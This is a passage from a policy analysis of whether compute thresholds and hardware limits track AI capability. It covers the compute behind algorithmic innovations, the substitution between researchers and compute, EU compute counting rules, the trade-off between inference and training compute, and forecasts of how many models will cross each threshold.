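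The remainder also includes access to compute. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A contract at the market price adds nothing to a company's value, because the payments cancel out the benefit. But Anthropic says that compute currently costs significantly more under short-term deals than under its multi-year contracts, so the long contracts are valuable. Investors are also paying for that advantage, which is a claim on chips rather than know-how.

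Knowledge that has leaked to rivals stays in the cost-based stock until depreciation removes it, but the share price drops as soon as investors expect competition to reduce profits, even though the company's models are as capable as before. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Nolan thinks this may reflect competitors' price cuts.

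Shareholders also don't capture the whole value of what a company knows. Some goes to staff as pay, and some to customers, who may gain much more than they pay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A buyer who could take full control and pursue only profit might put a different price on the same know-how.

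Past spending isn't a precise measure of capability either. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on the more expensive short-term compute deals, about half its spending on compute and infrastructure. Under the cost method, the extra expense counts as extra know-how. Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had about 75% as much data-centre capacity, measured in electrical power, at the end of the year. Cheaper chips, faster growth late in the year or different accounting could explain the mismatch.

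Treating a company's losses as spending can cause a larger error. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose. Most of the loss therefore reflected investors' optimism about the company, and almost none of it was research spending.

### What a regulator can learn from the figures

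Much development work falls outside the training run that a compute threshold counts. For every dollar spent on compute for its final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. The accounts don't measure how much capability a dollar of experiments adds, so it doesn't follow that the law misses nine-tenths of OpenAI's capability.

A regulator who ranked developers by their spending on know-how would have badly underestimated Z.ai. Its stock of intangible capital in 2025 was about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's in 2024. Yet by mid-2026, its GLM-5.2 was one of the models that the UK AI Security Institute placed only four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. Z.ai had kept spending in the meantime, but it had also learned from what others had found.

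The cost method works better for tracking one company over several years, because many of the method's errors stay roughly constant. If a developer's spending on experiments grows much faster than its spending on final training runs, the developer may be building up ability that will appear in a later model. The regulator would need to check that the accounting hadn't changed. Anthropic, for instance, pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to its models, while OpenAI did not under its arrangement with Microsoft before 2026. Epoch AI thinks such choices could change its estimates of each company's compute by 10% to 25%.

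Market value is a poor measure of know-how. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory don't have share prices of their own, and a price that moves by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day can't support a stable rule. Market value does show how much a company could spend in future. Anthropic's share offering raised almost twice its total operating costs since the start of 2025, and the company can spend that money on chips, staff and experiments.

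A regulator worried about dangerous abilities spreading would learn more from the cost of catching up than from either valuation. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A rival that knew everything OpenAI had learned could have trained its 2024 models for about $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion. Real followers know less, so they spend more. A regulator could estimate how much more by asking followers what they spent on experiments before they matched a given model, and how much of that went on repeating the leader's work.

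## Whether limits on hardware also limit the growth of know-how

The strongest defence of compute-based oversight starts from the fact that AI companies spend most of their R&D compute on experiments and data. If a company needs large numbers of chips to discover better methods, a government can track the growth of know-how by tracking chips and slow it by limiting them. This argument supports rules on hardware itself, such as export controls on AI chips or a cap on the computing any one company may use, but not a threshold that counts only the final training run.

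This defence holds only if new methods take a lot of compute to develop and companies cannot make up for missing chips with more or better researchers.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers reported using in these models and three predecessors. They range from the famous Transformer to obscure techniques for splitting a model across thousands of chips.

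For each innovation, Barnett made two estimates from the original research paper where it gave enough detail. The first was the total training compute of every model in the paper, including those trained only to test a single component. The second was the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The Transformer experiments, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips and a combined speed of 85 TFLOP/s. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, reaches about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

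Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computing operations to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. A 2021 method for dividing a model among chips, for example, took almost no operations but used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, the operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett summarises this as a doubling every year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

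Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. If anything, he thinks his method overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

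### Why the older innovations needed so little

The finding that half would survive is an average over ten years, and it hides a steep decline. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Sorting Barnett's published figures by date gives the following result:

| Innovation published in | Number of innovations | Number within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
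| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The median innovation of 2024 took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly sixty times the cap. With more careful use of compute, one of the eight, a DeepSeek method that took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, could probably have fit under the cap, but the others probably could not. However, the 2024 group is small, and most of it comes from DeepSeek's own reports. It also includes DeepSeek's large-scale test of a training method first published in 2022, so part of the rise reflects confirmation of old ideas.

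The result for eight H100s is even less informative about recent work, because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the ones from 2024.

A cap on hardware is also looser than a cap on operations, because researchers can run the same chips for longer. Eight H100s working at 40% of their top speed could do all the computation used to train GPT-2 in about a week, and could run the experiments behind the median 2024 innovation in a little over fourteen months. Those experiments would take ten years under a cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, which is Barnett's example of how a cap might work.

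Barnett projects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. He accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. But even in 2028, all the experiments behind a typical innovation would together use a hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett's figures underestimate the compute needed to develop the innovations because they cover only successful, published experiments. Companies also use compute on ideas that fail, and there can be many of these for each success. Karpathy's research agent, for example, tried about 35 changes to its small model for each one that helped. Many of the original papers also cover only small models, so someone else had to use more compute to show that the method still worked in a large one.

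Counting innovations also gives a minor fix the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the total gain to two innovations, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing. Developing the Transformer took a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute, while the Chinchilla experiments took about fifty times GPT-2's. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed researchers to develop the Transformer, the more valuable of the two, but not to discover Chinchilla's rebalancing, at least by the same experiments.

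Developers under a compute cap could discover a method such as the Transformer but would benefit less from it, because its advantage grows with compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods compute-dependent and includes mixture-of-experts designs among them. It contrasts these with compute-independent methods, which help about equally at every scale. Its examples include FlashAttention, which does the Transformer's central calculation with less movement of data in memory, and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order.

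One study tested the distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent methods by training small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together produced a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. These results are consistent with the study's theory, but neither model was large enough to show the predicted benefit.

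The evidence for the Transformer also doesn't fully fit its label. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, using translation models that took only about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. A method can evidently be very useful on one small task and still become more useful with scale.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A company short of chips could hire more people to choose its experiments better. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If σ is 0, the company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. If σ is 1, it doubles that amount, and if σ is 2, it quadruples it.

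The same number determines how much extra research a company gets from extra researchers when it can't buy more chips. A standard formula for research effort F is:

F = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is research compute and L is the number of researchers, each measured as a multiple of its starting level. The two halves give them equal importance at the start, which is an assumption. Holding K at 1 gives these results:

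| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is below 1 and hardware is fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. At a σ of 0.5, that ceiling is twice the starting level. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more, so the claim that hardware limits also limit know-how is much stronger if σ is below 1.

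Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate of 2.58 indicates that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

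Their alternative calculation uses experiments close to the size of a frontier model as the unit of research. Such an experiment takes more compute every year because frontier models keep growing, so its price rose faster than wages even though each operation became cheaper. The calculation estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

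Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu's spending figures imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was more than nine times its training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio never changed, but nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

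The assumption undermines the lower estimate in particular. If research compute is always a third of training compute, holding training compute fixed also holds research compute fixed. The regression can then measure only whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of computing.

The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, and further research could improve the extrapolation. If researchers could extrapolate from models a fixed fraction of the size, such as a thousandth, Whitfill and Wu's estimate wouldn't change. That fraction would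 have to keep shrinking for researchers to avoid needing ever larger experiments.

No later estimate has settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their results inconclusive and proposes better tests. A company could randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, though this would be expensive, or it could vary AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

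### When the researchers run on chips

AI agents have become a large part of the research workforce since those data end. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, its AI systems completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

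A day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a good researcher's. At OpenAI, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People there still choose the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up very little of what agents write. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

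Agents make hardware more important in one respect, because they need chips to run. A limit on hardware would restrict this new part of the workforce as well as the experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

But a fixed stock of chips could support millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues divide the roughly 10^13 tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 or so a model uses for a day of research. They get 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. With that many researchers, chips for experiments would be the scarce resource, and the value of σ would matter far more than it does now. OpenAI already calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

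Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how far better choices can replace experiment compute. They set eight AI research problems for 20 models and 24 human experts, allowing up to 40 hours on a single H100 for each attempt. The models and experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill wouldn't affect the scores. The baseline was the best expert attempt on each problem.

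The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, this multiplier has doubled about every three months among the leading models. Their final scores after the full 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are therefore improving faster at reaching a good result quickly than at surpassing it.

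Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Some adapted a published component, but none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this may reflect the short tasks more than a weakness of AI. Frontier research also seldom comes with a clear score. On four of the problems, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the multiplier of the two models tested, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

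The scale of these experiments limits what they can show about hardware controls. Forty hours on an H100 at 40% of its top speed is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is close to what the Transformer took in 2017 and about one two-thousandth of what the median innovation of 2024 took. TasteVal is good evidence that skill can replace compute in small experiments, but a hardware limit would hardly apply to experiments of that size. The gain is also a saving of time on the same chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn against reading it as an equal saving in the number of chips.

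Estimates for whole companies are still guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that the pace of AI progress would double if AI made research staff about five times as fast. In its interpretation, another forecasting model implies that staff would need to be about eight times as fast, and Anthropic's own statements imply about forty. All three figures imply that progress speeds up much less than staff do, but five and forty lead to very different forecasts.

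*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional staff or compute. It calculates that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI over a period when its models improved by about 16 points. If the reported gain is accurate, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value is further below 15%, but the effect of each point seems to be growing.

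An episode at OpenAI shows how a company can respond to a partial limit. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall, as researchers moved much of their work to models that the restriction didn't cover. A limit on the company's total number of chips would have prevented that response.

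### Which know-how a hardware limit would slow

A hardware limit would do most to slow knowledge that comes only from large runs. This includes scaling laws, the best design for a very large mixture-of-experts model, and whether a promising result from a small model holds at the frontier. It also includes the practical skill of keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, and synthetic data that takes millions of chip-hours to produce. Most of this knowledge helps the largest developers, so slowing it would slow the frontier.

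The same limit would have much less effect on faster ways of doing the same calculation, better rules for adjusting parameters, and small changes to a model's design. FlashAttention took 6 × 10^20 FLOP on hardware equal to two or three H100s. AI agents are improving fastest at this kind of work, where experiments are short and have a clear score. A shortage of chips would also push researchers towards this work.

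Once someone has discovered a method, limiting experiments does little to stop it from spreading. Chinchilla's result took 10^23 FLOP to establish, but others can learn it by reading the paper. Even when the inventors publish no code, AI agents increasingly do the work of reproducing a result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this skill on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. Export controls could therefore slow a country's own large-scale discoveries without stopping it from copying those of others, although it would still need chips to use them at full scale.

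A regulator that monitors hardware without limiting it gains less than the original defence implies. The number of chips a company devotes to research shows roughly how much the company is trying to learn, but not whether it succeeded.

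## Testing what a compute threshold misses and what it catches needlessly

A regulator with no power over chips still has to decide which models to examine, and most current laws use a threshold on training compute to make that choice. The threshold can miss a model that has the dangerous ability the law is meant to address, or catch a model that lacks it. Published estimates of models' abilities and training compute are good enough for a rough count of both mistakes, provided everyone defines training compute the same way.

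### What goes into the count

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models explains how to count compute. According to the summary in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider counts all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On that wording, experiments on other models don't count, because they don't update the released model's parameters. A provider notifying the Commission that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP must give its estimate and explain how it calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

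The Commission has a separate rule for small versions of large models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that if a developer distills a model, or quantises it (stores its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), the original model's compute counts too. The article discusses this for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22 for that threshold, and that it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A company can easily add the original's compute when it shrinks its own model, but if it trains on a rival's answers, it usually doesn't know how much compute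 the rival used.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended a narrower way of counting compute in 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes its main features. Developers would count only the end-to-end training of the model, leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development, and adapt the method to the context.

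Casper and colleagues think this would let developers move much of their work into the exempt categories. They would count everything a project uses, including data preparation, teacher models, and versions that the developer trained and then rejected. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the R1 model that taught it to reason. (DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3, so the teacher must have been an earlier version.)

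They make two exceptions. Developers needn't count the compute behind open models and data they get free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace it. Regulators might still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months, since otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model and restart its count from zero. Developers could also leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law doesn't discourage such work.

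The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers shows how much the choice of rule matters. R1 used about two operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters to write a token, so writing 4 billion tokens took 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting any answers that DeepSeek discarded.

| Work counted | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on R1's answers | 7.7 × 10^20 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
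| Writing the answers with R1 | 3 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Alibaba's original training of the Qwen model | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Training R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |

The largest total is nearly 10,000 times the smallest. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, an outsider who downloaded both open models would count only about 10^21 FLOP, while DeepSeek would have to include R1, for a total of 4 × 10^24. Even the largest total is below the European threshold, so the threshold would not have caught the student model under any count in the table.

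Counting experiments could make a bigger difference. Judging by the companies' spending, total R&D compute is up to about ten times the compute used for final runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and four times at MiniMax. A 10^25 threshold that included experiments could therefore be almost as strict as a 10^24 threshold that excluded them. Some research also contributes to several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that assigning its compute to any one of them will be partly arbitrary.

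Whether a threshold counts post-training compute matters more than it used to. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP, reportedly as much as its pre-training. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone, which would leave out half of such a model's training compute.

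### A procedure for judging a threshold

With the counting rule settled, a regulator can test a threshold in four steps:

1. Fix the capability of concern as a result on a particular test. For hacking, this could be finishing the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. The definition should also say which tools the model gets and how many tokens it may use.
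2. Find the least training compute among the models that pass. The search should include open and distilled models, because these are likely to have the lowest totals.
3. Project that minimum forward with a low and a high rate of algorithmic progress.
4. List the models that have the capability but fall below the threshold, and the models above it that lack the capability.

The lists give two error rates. The miss rate is the share of capable models that fall below the threshold. The needless rate is the share of caught models that lack the capability. A regulator who moves the threshold to lower one rate will usually raise the other.

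The minimum found in the second step is almost certainly too high, because few developers try to reach a dangerous capability with as little compute as possible and nobody has tested every model. Compute estimates for closed models can also be several times too high or too low, so a range is better than a single figure.

### How far a capability drifts in three years

Suppose that in 2023 the cheapest model with some capability took 10^25 FLOP, exactly the European threshold. If better methods and data divide the requirement by g every year, the least compute after t years is:

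C(t) = 10^25 / g^t

| Year | 2.5-fold progress a year | 5-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 |

By 2026 a developer could reach the capability with a sixteenth of the threshold compute at 2.5-fold progress, and with less than a hundredth at 5-fold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs $7 million, so the 2026 run would cost about $450,000 at the slower rate and $56,000 at the faster one. Computing has become cheaper since they made that estimate.

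The ratio between the two projections doubles every year. It is 8 after three years and would be 32 after five, so a long projection mostly reflects the assumed rate. Repeating the second step every year with new models is more reliable than trying to find the perfect rate.

The compute needed for a given capability can't keep falling forever. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites research by Huang and colleagues that found a size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data it sees. Common tasks take up the small model's capacity and leave too little for the rare ones. Many dangerous skills are probably rare, so the compute they need would fall more slowly than it does for, say, school mathematics.

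A regulator could keep catching the 2023 capability by lowering the threshold as fast as the compute needed for that capability falls, but the law would then cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, list 4 notable models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Their data leave out many obscure models, especially far below the frontier, so the last figure in particular is too low. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, similarly warns that more efficient designs may make FLOP-based definitions unsustainable.

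### Models on the wrong side of the line

The drift is less neat in real models. The table below uses two capabilities, reasoning at roughly the level of OpenAI's o1 and general ability close to GPT-5's. Epoch AI estimated all the compute figures.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability | 10^25 threshold | 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4 × 10^25, speculative | o1-level reasoning | Caught | Missed |
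| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | o1-level reasoning | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | GPT-5's level | Caught | Missed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Close to GPT-5's level | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Weaker than GPT-5 on many tasks | Caught needlessly | Caught needlessly |

The 10^26 threshold misses all four capable models and catches the one that falls short. These models are awkward cases picked to show the method, so their error rates can't be generalized to the whole market. "Missed" means only that a model doesn't trigger oversight automatically, since the European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold.

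The comparison between o1 and R1 depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after that, which makes the figure for o1 essentially the figure for GPT-4o. If o1 started from a smaller model, the tenfold gap would shrink. The estimate for R1 is firmer, and it shows that the European threshold missed a model with o1-level reasoning, which existed by January 2025 and used less than half the threshold amount of compute.

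The counting rule could reverse that result. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of its R&D compute went to final runs, but if the share was the same as MiniMax's and operations were proportional to spending, DeepSeek's full count would be about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that reasoning methods had made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training needs $20 million of pre-training with the new methods to match the performance that took $200 million of pre-training with the old ones.

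OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's total R&D compute probably grew. Epoch AI puts the spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regulator looking only at final training runs would have seen OpenAI scale back in a year when its R&D compute spending was projected to nearly double.

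Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the compute budget. It seems to have been right. The leading models of late 2026 take around 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), well above the estimate for GPT-4.5. But the next new method could cause another dip, and a dangerous model might arrive during it.

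### When longer reasoning replaces training

A user can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which uses more inference compute but leaves training compute unchanged. Ord sees two ways this could undermine thresholds.

A compute threshold can miss a model trained below it that performs like a model above it when someone uses enough inference compute. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that reaches the level of a 10^27 FLOP model by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. He cites a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, in which a tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. At that rate, four tenfold increases in inference compute would match an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, a range that includes the thousandfold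 gain in Ord's example.

The same study found that performance often stops improving after compute has increased by a few orders of magnitude. Ord accepts this, but notes that companies keep raising the limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

Running a model with extra reasoning for millions of users would be prohibitively expensive. But a criminal who wants one piece of information about a chemical weapon needs only a few good answers, so the expense gives the public less protection against the kinds of misuse that most worry legislators. Extra reasoning helps most with tasks that have many steps or easily checked answers, including a lot of programming tasks.

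Ord's other argument concerns inference compute that a developer uses during training. The developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without doing so, and repeats this with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, running its network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose.

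After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, the final network rated 3,055. However, most of what people want from a language model has no measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go. Ord says it is not at all clear that AlphaGo Zero's training process would work for language models.

European rules count inference compute used to produce training data, but under the American state laws a developer could achieve much of the improvement with compute that doesn't count toward the total. Ord adds that European oversight depends on the developer placing the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve a model internally before any outsider knew.

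### Measuring the exchange between training and inference

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests both arguments with public data. It examines whether inference compute would defeat MIRI's proposed international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

He took benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off on all four benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, expert knowledge and long documents. The pattern held for models from every half-year he examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

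Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. Both figures fit Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude would require one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

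With the correction, replacing training takes less inference, which changes the conclusion about Ord's example. Replacing a thousandfold difference in training would take three such exchanges. At 25-fold each, that is about 16,000 times the tokens, more than the 10,000 Ord supposed, but at 14.4-fold it is about 3,000 times, well within his figure. However, scores level off long before then, so the three exchanges probably can't follow one another.

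Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation needed. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. If a developer scales parameters and data equally, the smaller model has about a third of the parameters, and generating 14.4 times as many tokens takes about 4.5 times as many operations. Ruiloba Portilla mentions the problem with counting tokens but doesn't correct for it.

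The exchange rate also varies by task. He compared OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, which is mildly reassuring because dangerous tasks tend to be hard. But each comparison uses the same two models at only two levels of reasoning effort.

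A bigger gap is that Ruiloba Portilla measured only single runs. Someone attacking a computer system can try hundreds of times, needs to succeed only once, and can tell from the system itself which attempt worked. He lists repeated attempts as a subject for further study, and until someone studies them, the plateau in his data is weak evidence about hacking.

He found the argument about inference during training harder to dismiss. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size given by Chinchilla's formula, which makes them cheaper to run. By his median estimate, the cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of tests at a given score has fallen about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Developers can therefore generate long, careful reasoning for training far more cheaply. The repeated process Ord describes is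 becoming affordable, but these figures don't show that anyone has made it work.

If the test in the first step of the procedure allows only an ordinary number of tokens, the minimum training compute it finds may be about ten times too high for a user willing to pay for fourteen times as many tokens. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model.

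### How many models the thresholds will catch

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year because developers use more compute. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 how many models would be caught. They projected the world's total compute for AI, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

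| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives median forecasts with 90% intervals. For 2020–2023, the method's intervals contained every observed number, but Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to those years. It also estimated that there would be 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10^25 and only two above 10^26.

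These are not counts of models under legal duties. They include models released only in China, and image and video models that the EU Act may not cover. They leave out adapted versions of existing models, which the Act may cover. The American figures would also need sorting by developer, since one large company can account for several models.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year on their median forecasts. That would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But if a capability is dangerous at 10^25 FLOP today, it will still be dangerous when the largest models reach 10^28, and by then a moving threshold would no longer cover new models trained with 10^25.

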